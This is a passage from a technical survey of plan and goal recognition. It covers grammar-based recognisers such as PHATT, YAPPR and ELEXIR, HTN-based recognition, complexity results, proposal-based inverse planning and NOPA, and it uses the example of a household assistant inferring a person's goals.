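- Drive → Exit
- Pass → Left, Right
- Pass → Right, Left

Drive appears on both sides of the first four rules, so a journey can contain any number of manoeuvres. Passing is very unlikely if the driver prefers to go more slowly than the car in front. It is also unlikely near the driver's intended exit, though less so if the driver is aggressive. The probability of passing stays above zero even at the exit, because drivers sometimes fail to notice their exit.

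The full model has 14 plans, 7 actions, 40 rules and 15 features of the state. Three of these features are in the driver's mind: preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. The recogniser updates its estimates of these three with each new observation of the car.

A context-free grammar could in principle represent the same behaviour with a separate copy of each task for every pair of starting and finishing states. Pynadath and Wellman calculate that this can enlarge the grammar by a factor of |Q|ᵐ⁺¹, where |Q| is the number of states and m is the length of the longest rule. For the traffic model, which has 6 × 10¹⁴ states and rules of up to three symbols, the factor is about 10⁵⁹. A standard probabilistic model that tracks every combination of state and plan would need a table with more than 10²⁵ entries.

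Their algorithm avoids this by keeping a separate small table for each level of the plan. It also includes only the states that fit the latest observation, 18 of them in the traffic model. One full cycle of explaining the last observation, predicting the next action and updating its beliefs took one second of processor time on a Sun workstation.

Inference time grows with the square of the number of possible combinations of hidden features, and each added feature multiplies that number. Pynadath and Wellman therefore report that maintaining a probability distribution over arbitrary utility functions is intractable with the grammar (a utility function, like a reward function, assigns a number to each outcome). Maintaining one over a finite set of goals, such as the possible exits, or of driver types is tractable. A robot using such a grammar could learn whether Alice is in a hurry, but not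 exactly how she trades off time, taste and cost.

Each rule fixes the order of its steps, so ten steps that Alice can do in any order would need 3,628,800 rules. The algorithm also cannot use direct evidence about plans, such as Alice saying that she is making coffee. Pynadath and Wellman give the example of a driver in a convoy who announces a lane change by radio.

### Recognising several goals at once

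People often pursue several goals at once. Somebody at home might be doing the laundry, cleaning the kitchen and looking after a child, switching between the three every few minutes. For a parser, the resulting actions are like three sentences with their words mixed together.

Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman built PHATT, the Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker, to handle such cases. They based it on the model of plan execution that Goldman and colleagues proposed in 1999. Steps in a PHATT rule are unordered unless the rule specifies an order, so ten unordered steps need only one rule. An *explanation* in PHATT is a set of partly finished plans that together account for every observed action.

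*Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun and colleagues, 2022) shows how PHATT builds explanations, with an example from a program that teaches statistics. A student creates a sampler, which draws random letters, then creates a second sampler, then adds a part to the first. One explanation is that the student started a plan, left it for another and came back to it. When a new action arrives, PHATT looks for every way to attach it to an unfinished plan and every new plan it could begin. It copies the explanation for each possibility.

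PHATT then finds the probability of a goal by *weighted counting*. It adds up the probabilities of the explanations that contain the goal and divides by the total for all explanations:

P(g | O) = Σ P(e, O) over explanations e that contain g / Σ P(e, O) over all explanations e.

Suppose there are three explanations of what Alice has done so far: she wants only coffee (probability 0.02), only cereal (0.01), or both (0.01). The posterior probability that she wants coffee is then 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75, and the posterior probability that she wants cereal is 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5. These add up to more than one because she may want both.

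In *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008) calculate the probability of an explanation by multiplying the priors of its goals, the probabilities of the rules it uses and, for each observed action, one divided by the number of options open to the agent at that point. They assume the agent chose all its goals before starting. So if an explanation adds cereal as a goal only at the tenth action, the algorithm goes back and counts the first step of cereal among the options Alice had at each of the nine earlier actions. This lowers the explanation's probability, so a goal becomes less likely the longer she puts off starting it.

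The equal probabilities for options and rules keep the calculation simple, and Geib and colleagues say more realistic models of choice could replace them. Until someone fits such a model to data from real people, there is little reason to expect the posteriors to be calibrated.

### Why the number of explanations grows

PHATT's main difficulty is the number of explanations it produces. Given four actions from the statistics program, it produced 6,000, even though Mirsky and colleagues let a rule apply within itself at most three times. A rival recogniser, SBR, produced two. SBR builds one fixed graph of all the plans at the start, so it cannot produce plans of unlimited depth. The version they tested also could not handle interleaved plans. In tests on artificial libraries, plan depth affected running time more than the number of steps in each task or the number of ways to do it.

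*Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* (Geib, 2004) analyses how many explanations any complete algorithm, one that leaves no explanation out, must consider. The number can grow exponentially with the number of observations when many plans share the same possible first actions and the library leaves those actions unordered. Geib's later work gives an example from computer security. Almost every attack on a network begins with scanning it, whether the attacker wants to steal data, shut down a service or route traffic through somebody else's machine. If an observer sees ten scans and each could be the start of any of these three attacks, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 explanations, and more if some scans can belong to the same attack.

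In 2008, Geib and colleagues presented YAPPR (Yet Another Probabilistic Plan Recognizer), which reduces the computation needed for each explanation. PHATT copies the whole tree of every plan each time an explanation splits, but only the unfinished parts affect what can happen next. YAPPR keeps only those parts, called the *frontier*, and a record of the rules it has used. After Alice takes out the milk for her coffee, for instance, the frontier consists of Grounds and brew.

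They compared the two systems on artificial libraries with 100 root goals and plans of nine actions:

| Order of steps within each task | PHATT | YAPPR |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ordered | 41 ms | 7 ms |
| One fixed first step, the rest in any order | 19 ms | 7 ms |
| One fixed last step, the rest in any order | 193 ms | 20 ms |
| Any order | no answer within several minutes | 15.7 s |

YAPPR was faster in every case, but it took about 2,000 times as long on unordered plans as on fully ordered ones. Both systems still have to build the same number of explanations, and many household tasks have steps that can come in any order.

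In *On plan recognition and parsing*, Maraist, Geib and Goldman describe using YAPPR in a computer security system. Many plans began with the same actions, so YAPPR had to keep a separate explanation for each plan until a later action distinguished them. They rewrote the rules so that plans with the same first actions shared a single task representing those actions. This reduced the number of explanations, but the invented tasks made the system's conclusions harder for the people monitoring it to understand.

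### Building only the plans that an action justifies

ELEXIR, another of Geib's systems, builds as little of each plan as possible. *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition* adapts *combinatory categorial grammar*, a theory of language that puts most grammatical information in the dictionary entries for words. In ELEXIR, each action has one or more *categories*. A simple category names what the action achieves. A complex category such as G\{A, B} means that the action achieves G if A and B have already happened, in either order.

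Geib's example has four actions with these categories:

- a has category A
- b has category B
- c has category G′\{A, B}
- d has category G\G′

In the kitchen, a could be taking a mug, b grinding beans, c brewing black coffee (G′) and d adding milk to make white coffee (G). If the observer sees a, b, c and d in that order, ELEXIR produces five explanations:

| Explanation | What it means in the kitchen |
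|---|---|
| {G} | All four actions make one white coffee |
| {G′, G\G′} | Alice made a black coffee and added the milk to a different one |
| {A, G′\{A}, G\G′} | The mug is for something else, and she brewed with the ground beans and an unseen mug |
| {B, G′\{B}, G\G′} | The ground beans are for something else, and she brewed with the mug and unseen coffee |
| {A, B, G′\{A, B}, G\G′} | All four actions belong to separate plans |

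The four less obvious explanations allow for plans that the observer has not yet seen. If ELEXIR assumed at once that the mug was for the coffee, it could not use the mug to explain a later action, such as arranging flowers. It keeps these alternatives even when the simplest explanation is by far the most probable.

The designer has to decide which action holds the plan's structure. Geib calls this action the *head*, the linguists' term for the main word of a phrase. In one example, a bank robber called Leslie picks up a bag, picks up a gun and enters a bank. Threatening the teller is the head of the robbery, so before that happens ELEXIR has only one explanation, that Leslie did each of the three things for its own sake. This keeps the number of explanations down, but it delays recognition until the most important action has happened.

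Geib's remedy is to add a possible goal to an explanation and see how much more probable the explanation becomes. If each of Leslie's three actions has a prior of 1 in 1,000 as a separate goal, and robbing a bank has a prior of 1 in 100,000, then replacing the three goals with one robbery raises the product of the priors from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of 10,000. The actions would also fit a plan to sell the gun, but Geib considers that much less likely in a bank, so it would score lower.

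The score can rank goals, but Geib does not present it as a probability, so an assistant could not use it to tell whether it is 80 per cent sure of a goal. *SLIM* (2017), which introduces another plan recogniser, notes that the grammar sacrifices complete plans for compactness. Geib tested ELEXIR only on small examples and calls the evidence for its speed anecdotal.

### Hierarchical task networks

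Most of these grammars describe how a task breaks down into steps, but not whether the steps are possible. A grammar for making coffee, for example, has the same rules when there are no beans. A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) describes both. Its rules, called methods, break large tasks into smaller ones, and its actions have preconditions and effects, as in classical planning. A plan must follow the methods and be executable from the current state.

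This makes HTNs expressive but hard to reason about. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo) proves that merely checking whether a given plan solves an HTN problem is NP-complete, even for very simple problems, so no known method is fast in every case.

*Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) shows how to recognise goals with an ordinary HTN planner. It adds a new top-level task with one method for each candidate goal, and forces the plan to include the observed actions, using markers like those of Ramírez and Geffner. The planner must choose a goal to find a plan, so one call is enough however many goals there are. It returns a single goal and a plan for it, without a probability.

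Höller and colleagues tested the method on two sets of problems. The Monroe domain, which concerns responses to disasters, has 10 types of goal and nearly 2,000 specific versions, such as clearing a particular road. The Kitchen domain has 5 starters, 30 main courses and 5 desserts, which make 1,080 menus if the starter and dessert are optional. The planner found a solution for 84 per cent of the Monroe problems, with a median time of 43 seconds, and for 99 per cent of the Kitchen problems, with a median of 3.7 seconds. When the researchers removed a fifth of the observations, it solved 61 per cent of the Monroe problems and 85 per cent of the Kitchen problems.

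One type of goal in Monroe, providing heat for a particular person, was almost impossible to recognise in full. The actions only restore electricity and turn on the heating where that person is, so if several people are there, an observer cannot tell which of them the goal concerns. Similarly, in Kitchen, an observer who has seen a complete starter and main course cannot tell whether a dessert will follow.

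The planner's preference for short plans also causes mistakes. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) gives an example in which one goal has plans that cost 3 and 5, another has a plan that costs 6, and the observations fit only the plans that cost 5 and 6. The 2018 method picks the first goal because 5 is less than 6. But an agent with that goal would have followed a plan that costs 2 more than necessary, while an agent with the second goal would have had no extra cost. With a Boltzmann likelihood and β = 1, the second goal gets a posterior of 0.88.

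### Adding probabilities to hierarchical recognition

The 2026 framework describes how a goal leads to observations in three stages.

In the *decomposition* stage, the agent chooses a method for each task by the Boltzmann rule. With β = 1, the agent has a 0.88 probability of choosing a way of making soup that costs 2 less than the only alternative.

In the *ordering* stage, the agent repeatedly picks at random from the actions possible at that moment. If the soup takes four actions and only the first two can come in either order, each order has a probability of 0.5.

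The *observation* stage accounts for the observer's uncertainty about how many actions the agent has completed. With four actions, the agent may have completed any number from zero to four, and the framework gives each possibility a probability of 0.2.

If the observer misses nothing and has seen the first two actions, the probability of this route to the observations is 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.088. For a plan with nine actions, the last factor would be 0.1 instead of 0.2, so when two plans fit equally well, the shorter one gets a higher probability.

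An exact likelihood would sum these products over every possible plan, which is usually impractical, so the recogniser compares two plans for each goal: the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations and the lowest-cost plan overall. This comparison resembles that of Masters and Sardina, but it also accounts for how many choices the agent had along the way.

For 1,080 menus, this would take 2,160 calls to the planner. To save time, the recogniser first asks the planner for a goal that fits the observations, removes that goal and asks again until it has five. It then calculates posteriors for those five alone. The results for Kitchen when the observer missed no actions were:

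| Share of the plan observed | 2018 method correct | 2026 method's top goal correct | True goal among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 22.3% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 72.9% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 100.0% |

The new method does better than the 2018 method early on but worse later. The paper attributes the later results to the test plans, which come from cost-minimising planners and so match the 2018 method's assumption that the agent minimises cost. The new method took an average of 23.9 seconds per problem, compared with 5.1 seconds for the 2018 method.

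In the Monroe domain, after a tenth of the plan, the new method had the true goal among its top three answers in 65 per cent of problems, while the old method was correct in 30 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the new method had three guesses and the old method had one. The test also left out problems that took the old method more than 500 seconds.

The last column of the table matters most for an assistant that relies on the posteriors. After a fifth of the plan, the true menu is missing from the five in more than three quarters of cases. It was on the original list, but the shortcut that made the calculation feasible removed it. The recogniser then gives the true menu a probability of zero and divides all the probability among five wrong ones.

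### A grammar as a prior over goals

Grammars can serve two purposes in goal recognition, and most of these systems concentrate on one. A grammar can model how plans unfold, which supplies the likelihood P(O | G). This lets a recogniser identify subtasks and predict the next action, and lets goals share rules. Making coffee and preparing cereal, for example, both use the rule for fetching milk.

A grammar can also generate the goals themselves, which supplies the prior P(G). The 2026 HTN framework instead starts from a list of 1,080 menus and gives each the same prior, although every menu combines at most three dishes. A grammar would need only 40 probabilities for the dishes and two more for whether the meal includes a starter and a dessert.

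With a recursive rule, a grammar can cover an unlimited number of goals. Suppose a morning consists of one task with probability 0.4, or of one task followed by another morning with probability 0.6. Each task is coffee with probability 0.3, a bagel with probability 0.2, starting the dishwasher with probability 0.05, or one of various others. The probability that Alice will have coffee, then a bagel, and then start the dishwasher is

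0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000432.

Every finite sequence of these tasks has a probability above zero, even if nobody listed it in advance or has seen Alice do it before. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to one.

ELEXIR's prior treats each type of goal as independent and gives exactly n instances of goal c a probability of P(c)ⁿ(1 − P(c)). If P(coffee) is 0.3, the probability of no coffee is 0.7, of one coffee 0.21 and of two coffees 0.063. Geib acknowledges that this almost certainly overestimates how often people repeat a goal. Independence is also doubtful, since someone who makes coffee may be more likely to want breakfast. A rule for "coffee and a bagel" could capture that, but somebody would have to write it or learn it from data.

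Such a prior gives the probability of a combined goal once the recogniser has generated it. The recogniser still has to find the few combinations worth checking among all those the rules allow.

### When no rule fits

In a plain probabilistic grammar, an action that fits no rule gives every goal zero probability. If Alice takes out the milk and then picks up a vase, neither Coffee nor Cereal can explain the vase, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. YAPPR likewise stops and reports failure when it has no explanations left. An assistant can at least detect this failure, but it would happen often because people regularly do things that nobody wrote a rule for.

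The YAPPR paper suggests adding rules that let any single action be a goal, and ELEXIR assumes this already. Every action then has an explanation, but the most probable one may be wrong. Suppose Alice wants a mug to hold some flowers. Making coffee has a prior of 0.3 and begins with taking a mug half the time, for a joint probability of 0.15, while taking a mug for its own sake has a prior of 0.001. When she takes the mug, coffee gets a posterior of 0.993.

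She then puts the flowers in the mug, which the grammar can explain only as a separate goal. Leaving aside the options at each step, this multiplies the probabilities of both explanations by the same small number, so the robot's probability that she wants coffee stays at 0.993 even though the mug now has flowers in it. A model that tracks the state, such as an HTN, could at least rule out brewing coffee in that mug.

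The 2026 framework allows for actions unrelated to the goal, such as those involving the soup-maker's plate, by treating them as extra steps that the agent adds during the ordering stage. The paper proves that this works with a planner that can insert such steps and always finds a plan if one exists. The experiments did not test this because no suitable planner was available.

In one problem, the 2018 method correctly recognises that an agent is making spaghetti carbonara. When the agent also takes the stray action of adding milk to a second pan, the method concludes that the agent is making carbonara and vanilla pudding. When the stray action is instead adding spaghetti to a third pan, the planner finds no plan at all. The more ways a grammar has of combining goals, the more likely it is that some combination will account for a stray action, as the pudding did. An assistant would know that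 its model did not fit if the planner found no plan, but if the method inferred a pudding, the assistant might start helping to make one that the agent did not want.

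## Why listing every goal fails, and how goals can be proposed instead

A grammar or a planner can evaluate a combination of tasks only after something has selected it. Selection would be unnecessary if a recogniser could check every combination, and planners are fast enough to make that seem possible.

### The cost of checking every goal

The argument for checking every goal is that a planner can evaluate each one in one or two quick calls, and that total computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals.

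The 2010 method of Ramírez and Geffner makes two planner calls per goal, but a recogniser can work with less than full planning. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people plan only a little at a time, so its recogniser gives the simulated planner a fixed budget of search steps. With G goals, a budget of B and T observed actions, the number of search steps needed for exact inference grows as G × B × T. For 800 goals, a budget of 100 and 12 actions, this comes to 960,000 search steps, which a laptop can handle.

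G grows exponentially with the number of facts. The household with 20 yes/no facts has about 3.5 billion possible goals. At two planner calls per goal and a tenth of a second per call, updating the robot's beliefs once would take about 22 years. Finishing within a second would take 700 million processors. A planner a thousand times faster, or a rule that discards 999 of every 1,000 goals without checking them, would cut the time to eight days, but adding six more facts about the home would then raise it to 16 years. No conceivable speed-up would be enough for the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible buildings in the Minecraft assistance game.

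### Why a cleverer algorithm may not help

A recogniser cannot, in general, find the most probable goal without considering every possible goal, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. This follows from results in complexity theory, which studies how the time a problem takes grows with its size. Some other problems do allow a shortcut. For example, a route planner can find the shortest way across a city without listing every route.

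Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, started from inverse planning models that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had used to explain people's guesses about where a figure in a maze was heading. In these models the figure pursues one goal at a time, though it may switch goals or work through subgoals. Blokpoel showed that a computer can solve them efficiently. But people often want several things at once. In his example, a boy with a rumbling stomach rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar, and his mother infers that he is hungry and wants something sweet. A one-goal model would need a separate entry for every combination of goals, so the list would grow exponentially. A model with a separate variable for each goal is much more compact, but Blokpoel proved that finding the best combination of goals in it is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm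 is fast in every case.

His proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a goal recognition problem. The puzzle has yes/no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives required values for up to three variables and is met if at least one of them has its required value. In the proof, each variable becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks, and each condition becomes an observed action. For example, Alice might fill the kettle only if she wants tea, wants porridge or does not want juice. Finding a set of goals that explains all her actions solves the puzzle, so a fast method for finding such goals would also solve the puzzle quickly.

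The proof concerns the worst case, so a particular kitchen may be much easier. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, studied what makes the problem easier. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, summarise the results:

| What stays small | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
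| Number of observed actions, options per action, number of simultaneous goals | No |
| Number of observed actions, options per action, possible values of each goal | No |
| Number of simultaneous goals, possible values of each goal | Yes |
| Possible values of each goal, doubt about the best explanation | Yes |

A goal's values are the forms it can take, such as little, medium or big hunger. "Doubt" here means one minus the probability of the best explanation. Blokpoel's thesis concluded that either few simultaneous goals or little doubt was enough alone, but later results also require each goal to have few values.

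In the household example, each fact in a goal can only be true, false or unspecified. If the robot assumed that Alice cares about at most three facts at a time, the 3.5 billion possible goals would shrink to 9,920. Checking them would still take 33 minutes, and the robot would miss her goal if she cared about four facts. It also cannot count on having little doubt about her goal, because doubt is usually greatest early in a plan, when help would save the most time.

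Settling for an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty either. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij point out that "approximate" can mean at least three things. A recogniser might return a goal that is nearly as probable as the best one, even if it is a different breakfast. It might return a goal that resembles the best one, such as the right drink with the wrong food, even if that combination is improbable. Or it might return the best goal with only a small chance of error. For Bayesian inference in general, each of these can be as intractable as finding the exact answer.

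One sampling method fills in the unobserved facts at random, finds the best explanation for that version of the world, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. A few samples are enough if most versions of the world lead to the same explanation. Finding the explanation for each version is also fast if every variable has few values and the connections between variables are mostly local. Without such conditions, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of unobserved facts. Sampling is therefore useful to an assistant only in situations where a few samples are informative.

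### Proposing goals from what the person has already done

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the subgoals a person has already achieved to propose what the full goal might be. When a friend boils a kettle, most people think of tea without listing everything else boiling water is good for. The recogniser likewise draws candidate goals quickly from a *proposal distribution*, and a slower model then checks them. The distribution learns which subgoals tend to occur together, so it can complete a goal from the part the person has finished. Drawing a candidate takes about the same time however many goals are possible.

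The method, open-ended sequential inverse plan search, repeats these steps after every observed action:

1. It draws N new goals from the proposal distribution, based on the latest state and action.
2. For each new goal, it simulates how someone with that goal would have planned from the beginning, and works out how probable that makes all the actions so far.
3. It gives each new goal a weight.
4. For each goal kept from earlier steps, it multiplies the existing weight by the probability of the latest action.
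5. It draws N goals from the whole collection, with heavier goals more likely to survive, and merges any duplicates.

The weight of a newly proposed goal g is

w(g) = P(g) · P(O | g) / Q(g),

where Q(g) is the probability that the proposal distribution produces g. The top of the fraction is the prior times the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. Dividing by Q(g) stops a goal from looking probable merely because the source proposes it often. Suppose coffee and flowers have equal priors of 0.5 and Alice's actions have a likelihood of 0.4 under both, but the source proposes coffee 80 times in 100 and flowers 20 times. Each coffee proposal gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each flowers proposal gets 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1. The 80 coffees then weigh 20 in total, and so do the 20 flowers, which restores the equal probabilities that the two goals should have.

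In one example, someone builds a word from lettered blocks. The person puts *i* on top of a tower that already reads *nk*, and there is a *p* among the other blocks, so the source proposes *pink*. The person then puts a *t* on top of the *p*. Anyone spelling *pink* would now have to lift the *t* off and put it aside, which wastes two steps. With β = 1, this makes the move about seven times less probable for someone spelling *pink* than a direct alternative. The weight of *pink* falls, and the word drops out when the method draws its next set of goals. A system that only completed words would still favour *pink*, since the tower still reads *ink*.

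The amount of computation now depends mainly on the number of proposals (N) instead of the number of possible goals (G). With 20 proposals in place of 800 words, the recogniser does about a fortieth of the planning. It must check each new goal against all the earlier actions, so in principle the work could grow with the square of the number of actions. In practice, reusing earlier calculations keeps the work close to proportional to the number of actions.

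### Testing the method on lettered blocks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method with people in a game called Block Words. They recruited 100 participants in the United States and showed each one eight of 16 animated scenes, so 50 people saw each scene. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. The animation paused at several points, and participants could type in as many guesses as they liked and delete old ones. A correct answer earned a bonus of ten cents divided by the number of guesses, which discouraged long lists. When a participant listed n guesses, the researchers assigned each word a probability of 1/n.

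The scenes came in four types:

- In the *bottom-up friendly* scenes, the person stacks the word more or less in order, so completing the visible letters is enough.
- In the *irrational alternatives* scenes, some obvious completions make no sense given the person's actions, as with *pink*.
- In the *garden path* scenes, the first moves suggest a word but turn out to be preparation for another one.
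- In the *uncommon words* scenes, the target is a longer or rarer word, such as *wizard* or *banish*.

The researchers compared people's guesses with those of three systems: the full method, the proposal source alone, and exact inference over every word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words, depending on the scene). They measured overlap by dividing the probability that two sets of guesses share by the total probability that either covers. If one observer splits evenly between *pink* and *sink* and another names only *pink*, the overlap is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33.

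The full method's overlap with people was 0.33 to 0.36, depending on the number of samples, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals alone. Two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44. The differences between the methods are small, and the researchers had tuned the models to resemble the participants. In the scenes with irrational alternatives, both people and the full method were considerably more accurate than proposals alone, which is a clearer sign that people do more than complete words. The full method matched people best with only two samples, which suggests that people keep very few possibilities in mind.

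An assistant needs to be right more than it needs to resemble people. For that purpose, the more useful figures are the average probability that each system gave to the true word and the time it took on a laptop:

| Method | Probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, quick planner | 0.153 | 0 | 7.31 |
| Exact inference, careful planner | 0.186 | 0 | 37.95 |
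| Full method, 2 samples, quick planner | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.08 |
| Full method, 20 samples, quick planner | 0.173 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Full method, 20 samples, careful planner | 0.204 | 0.080 | 2.14 |
| Proposals alone, 20 samples | 0.147 | 0.052 | 0.001 |

With 20 samples, the full method was about 17 times as fast as exact inference with either planner, and slightly more accurate. The higher accuracy is surprising because the method only approximates exact inference. With enough samples, the two should give the same probabilities, but a gap remained even at 50. The method was probably more accurate because a small sample concentrates probability on the words that the visible letters suggest, and in most of these scenes the true word was one of them. If so, the extra accuracy depends on the scenes and might not carry over to a home.

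The standard deviations matter for an assistant that acts on probabilities. With two samples, the standard deviation of the true word's probability across runs was larger than its mean, so the robot could be nearly certain of a goal on one run and give it almost no probability on the next, with the same evidence. More samples reduce this variation but don't improve average accuracy. These figures don't measure whether the probabilities are calibrated.

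### Proposing household goals with a neural network

*NOPA* uses the same combination in a simulated home, where an assistant watches a person and helps at the same time. The five kinds of task are setting a table, loading a dishwasher, stocking a fridge, preparing a meal and getting snacks. Each goal specifies how many of each object should end up where. Of the 661 possible goals, 315 are for the dishwasher, 315 are for the fridge and 31 are for the other three tasks combined.

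A neural network proposes 20 goals by comparing the current state of the home with its state at the start. It isn't given the sequence of actions, because it was trained on someone working alone and an assistant's help would change the order in which things happen. For each proposed goal, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps. If the person does something that isn't in the predicted plan for a goal, the assistant discards that goal. When the assistant has no goals left, or reaches the end of the 15 steps, it draws 20 more.

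In one episode, a person is setting a kitchen table for three. At step 2 they walk towards the dishwasher, so the assistant discards goals that involve the apples and salmon nearby. At step 8 the person picks up a fork, and the assistant becomes confident that somebody needs a place at a table, so it goes to fetch a plate. Two steps later, the person heads for the kitchen table, which rules out the coffee table. The assistant settles on three places only after more actions.

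The assistant picks a subgoal that many of its current candidate goals share and that it can reach sooner than the person could. If it is sure the person needs the plates but not sure which table they are for, it hands them to the person. It can also put back objects the person turns out not to need.

The researchers trained the network on 6,000 episodes in five apartments, with a planner playing the person, and tested the assistant on 100 episodes in two other apartments. They measured speed-up, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number needed with help, minus one. An assistant that knew the true goal achieved 1.29, so the person took about 2.3 times as many steps alone as with its help. NOPA scored lower but beat every other method that had to infer the goal. Replacing the network with random proposals made NOPA's inferences much worse, and removing the inverse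 planning check significantly reduced the speed-up. Acting on the network's single most probable goal helped less than keeping 20 goals, especially when the network had trained on only 300 episodes.

Ten people then took the planner's place in a total of 40 trials. The methods ranked in the same order, and NOPA did not do significantly worse with people than with the planner. With so few people, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

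Unlike the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, NOPA does not divide by the proposal probability. It estimates how likely a subgoal is by counting how many of its remaining goals include it. If the network proposes coffee four times as often as it should, and Alice's actions fit coffee and flowers equally well, coffee will keep that advantage. The check is also stricter. An action either belongs to the predicted plan or it does not, so one wasted step can eliminate the true goal, as in the 2009 method of Ramírez and Geffner, although here the network can propose it again later. These choices make the assistant simple and fast, but its probabilities partly reflect which goals its network tends to propose. The tests would not have revealed much of this, since every test goal came from the same five kinds of task as the training goals.

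### Goal lists that change during use

A home assistant's list of possible goals will also change. Alice may buy a waffle iron, which adds making waffles to the list, or walk from the kitchen to the study, which removes making coffee. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of goal recognition in which the list can change while the system is running. In its example, a conference visitor has a day off in Massachusetts. An observer might first want to know which town the visitor is heading for, then which attraction there, and then which exhibition in a museum.

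Their definition separates the work into three phases. In *domain learning*, the system learns about the environment before it is given any goals. In *goal adaptation*, it receives a list of goals and prepares for them. In *inference*, it observes some actions and picks the goal that best explains them. A new list requires only adaptation and inference, and new actions with the same list require only inference. The planning methods do most of their work during inference. Recognisers that learn by trial and error do most of theirs during adaptation, because they usually train a separate behaviour model for each goal.

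Shamir and colleagues adapt to new goals faster by reusing old training. During domain learning, their system learns to reach a few base goals, such as three corners of a grid, and builds a table for each one that scores every action in every square. For a new goal, the system averages those tables, giving more weight to base goals that lie in a similar direction from the current square. If the new goal is to the north-east, the table for the north-eastern corner gets the most weight.

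The new system took 1.56 seconds per new goal, compared with 485 seconds for GRAQL, an earlier method that trains from scratch. On an open grid with four possible goals, the new system picked the right goal 90 per cent of the time after seeing a tenth of the path, and GRAQL did so 95 per cent of the time. Both were always right after half the path. In a test with two walls and two possible goals, the new system was right 90 per cent of the time after a tenth of the path and GRAQL 80 per cent, but each figure comes from only ten runs. Shamir and colleagues expect the averaging to fail where the best action changes abruptly between places. This happens constantly in a kitchen, where a robot's position relative to the coffee is little help in working out how to make it.

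They consider GRNet, a neural network by Chiari and colleagues, more promising when the list of goals changes. It can handle any new set of goals without further training, as long as somebody has listed all the facts from which the goals are built.

Research on changing goal lists has grown since then. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared set of tests and six recognisers, four of which can adapt to new goals in practice. In each problem, the recogniser is given three to nine goals at a time, always including the true one.

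These systems address a different problem from proposals. At 1.56 seconds per goal, they would take about 170 years to prepare for 3.5 billion goals. The systems also need someone to supply each new list of goals, whereas a proposal source generates its own. A proposal source could suggest 20 goals, and a fast recogniser could then prepare for only those.

### Goals that the source rarely proposes

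Dividing by the proposal probability Q(g) corrects a skewed source only if the source can produce the true goal. If Q(g) is zero for that goal, it never enters the sample, and its estimated posterior stays at zero even if it explains the person's actions well.

A small Q(g) is nearly as bad when there are few samples. If the source proposes the true goal with probability q, the chance that at least one of N proposals is the true goal is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ:

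| Probability of proposing the true goal | 2 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |

With q = 0.01, the recogniser needs about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of including the true goal even once.

Missing the true goal also makes the recogniser's confidence unreliable. Suppose the evidence leaves coffee and flowers equally probable, but the source proposes coffee 99 times in 100. With two samples, both proposals will be coffee 98 per cent of the time, and the recogniser will give coffee a probability of 1. In nearly all the remaining cases, it will draw one of each and give flowers a posterior of 0.99, because their weight is increased to make up for how rarely they are proposed. Both estimates are far from the correct 0.5. The weights are correct on average over many runs, but an assistant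 has to act on the result of one run.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues saw this happen with the word *chump*, in a scene whose moves they designed to make *jump* and *hump* seem likely. Most participants didn't think of *chump* until the twelfth and last step, and neither the full method nor the proposals alone did much better with two samples. Exact inference gave the word a noticeable probability by the tenth step, despite its low prior, because it had been evaluating *chump* from the beginning. Enough evidence can overcome a low prior, but if a goal is unlikely to be proposed, the recogniser may never evaluate the evidence for it.

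Proposing new goals after each action gives the recogniser more chances to find the true goal, and achieved subgoals make that goal easier to propose. The grammar for Alice's mornings assigns a probability of 0.000432 to coffee followed by a bagel and then the dishwasher, so a recogniser that drew goals from the grammar would need about 6,900 draws for a 95 per cent chance of including that goal. Once she has made the coffee and the bagel, the probability that she will start the dishwasher and then stop is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.012, so about 250 draws give the same chance. By then, however, the robot can help only with the dishwasher.

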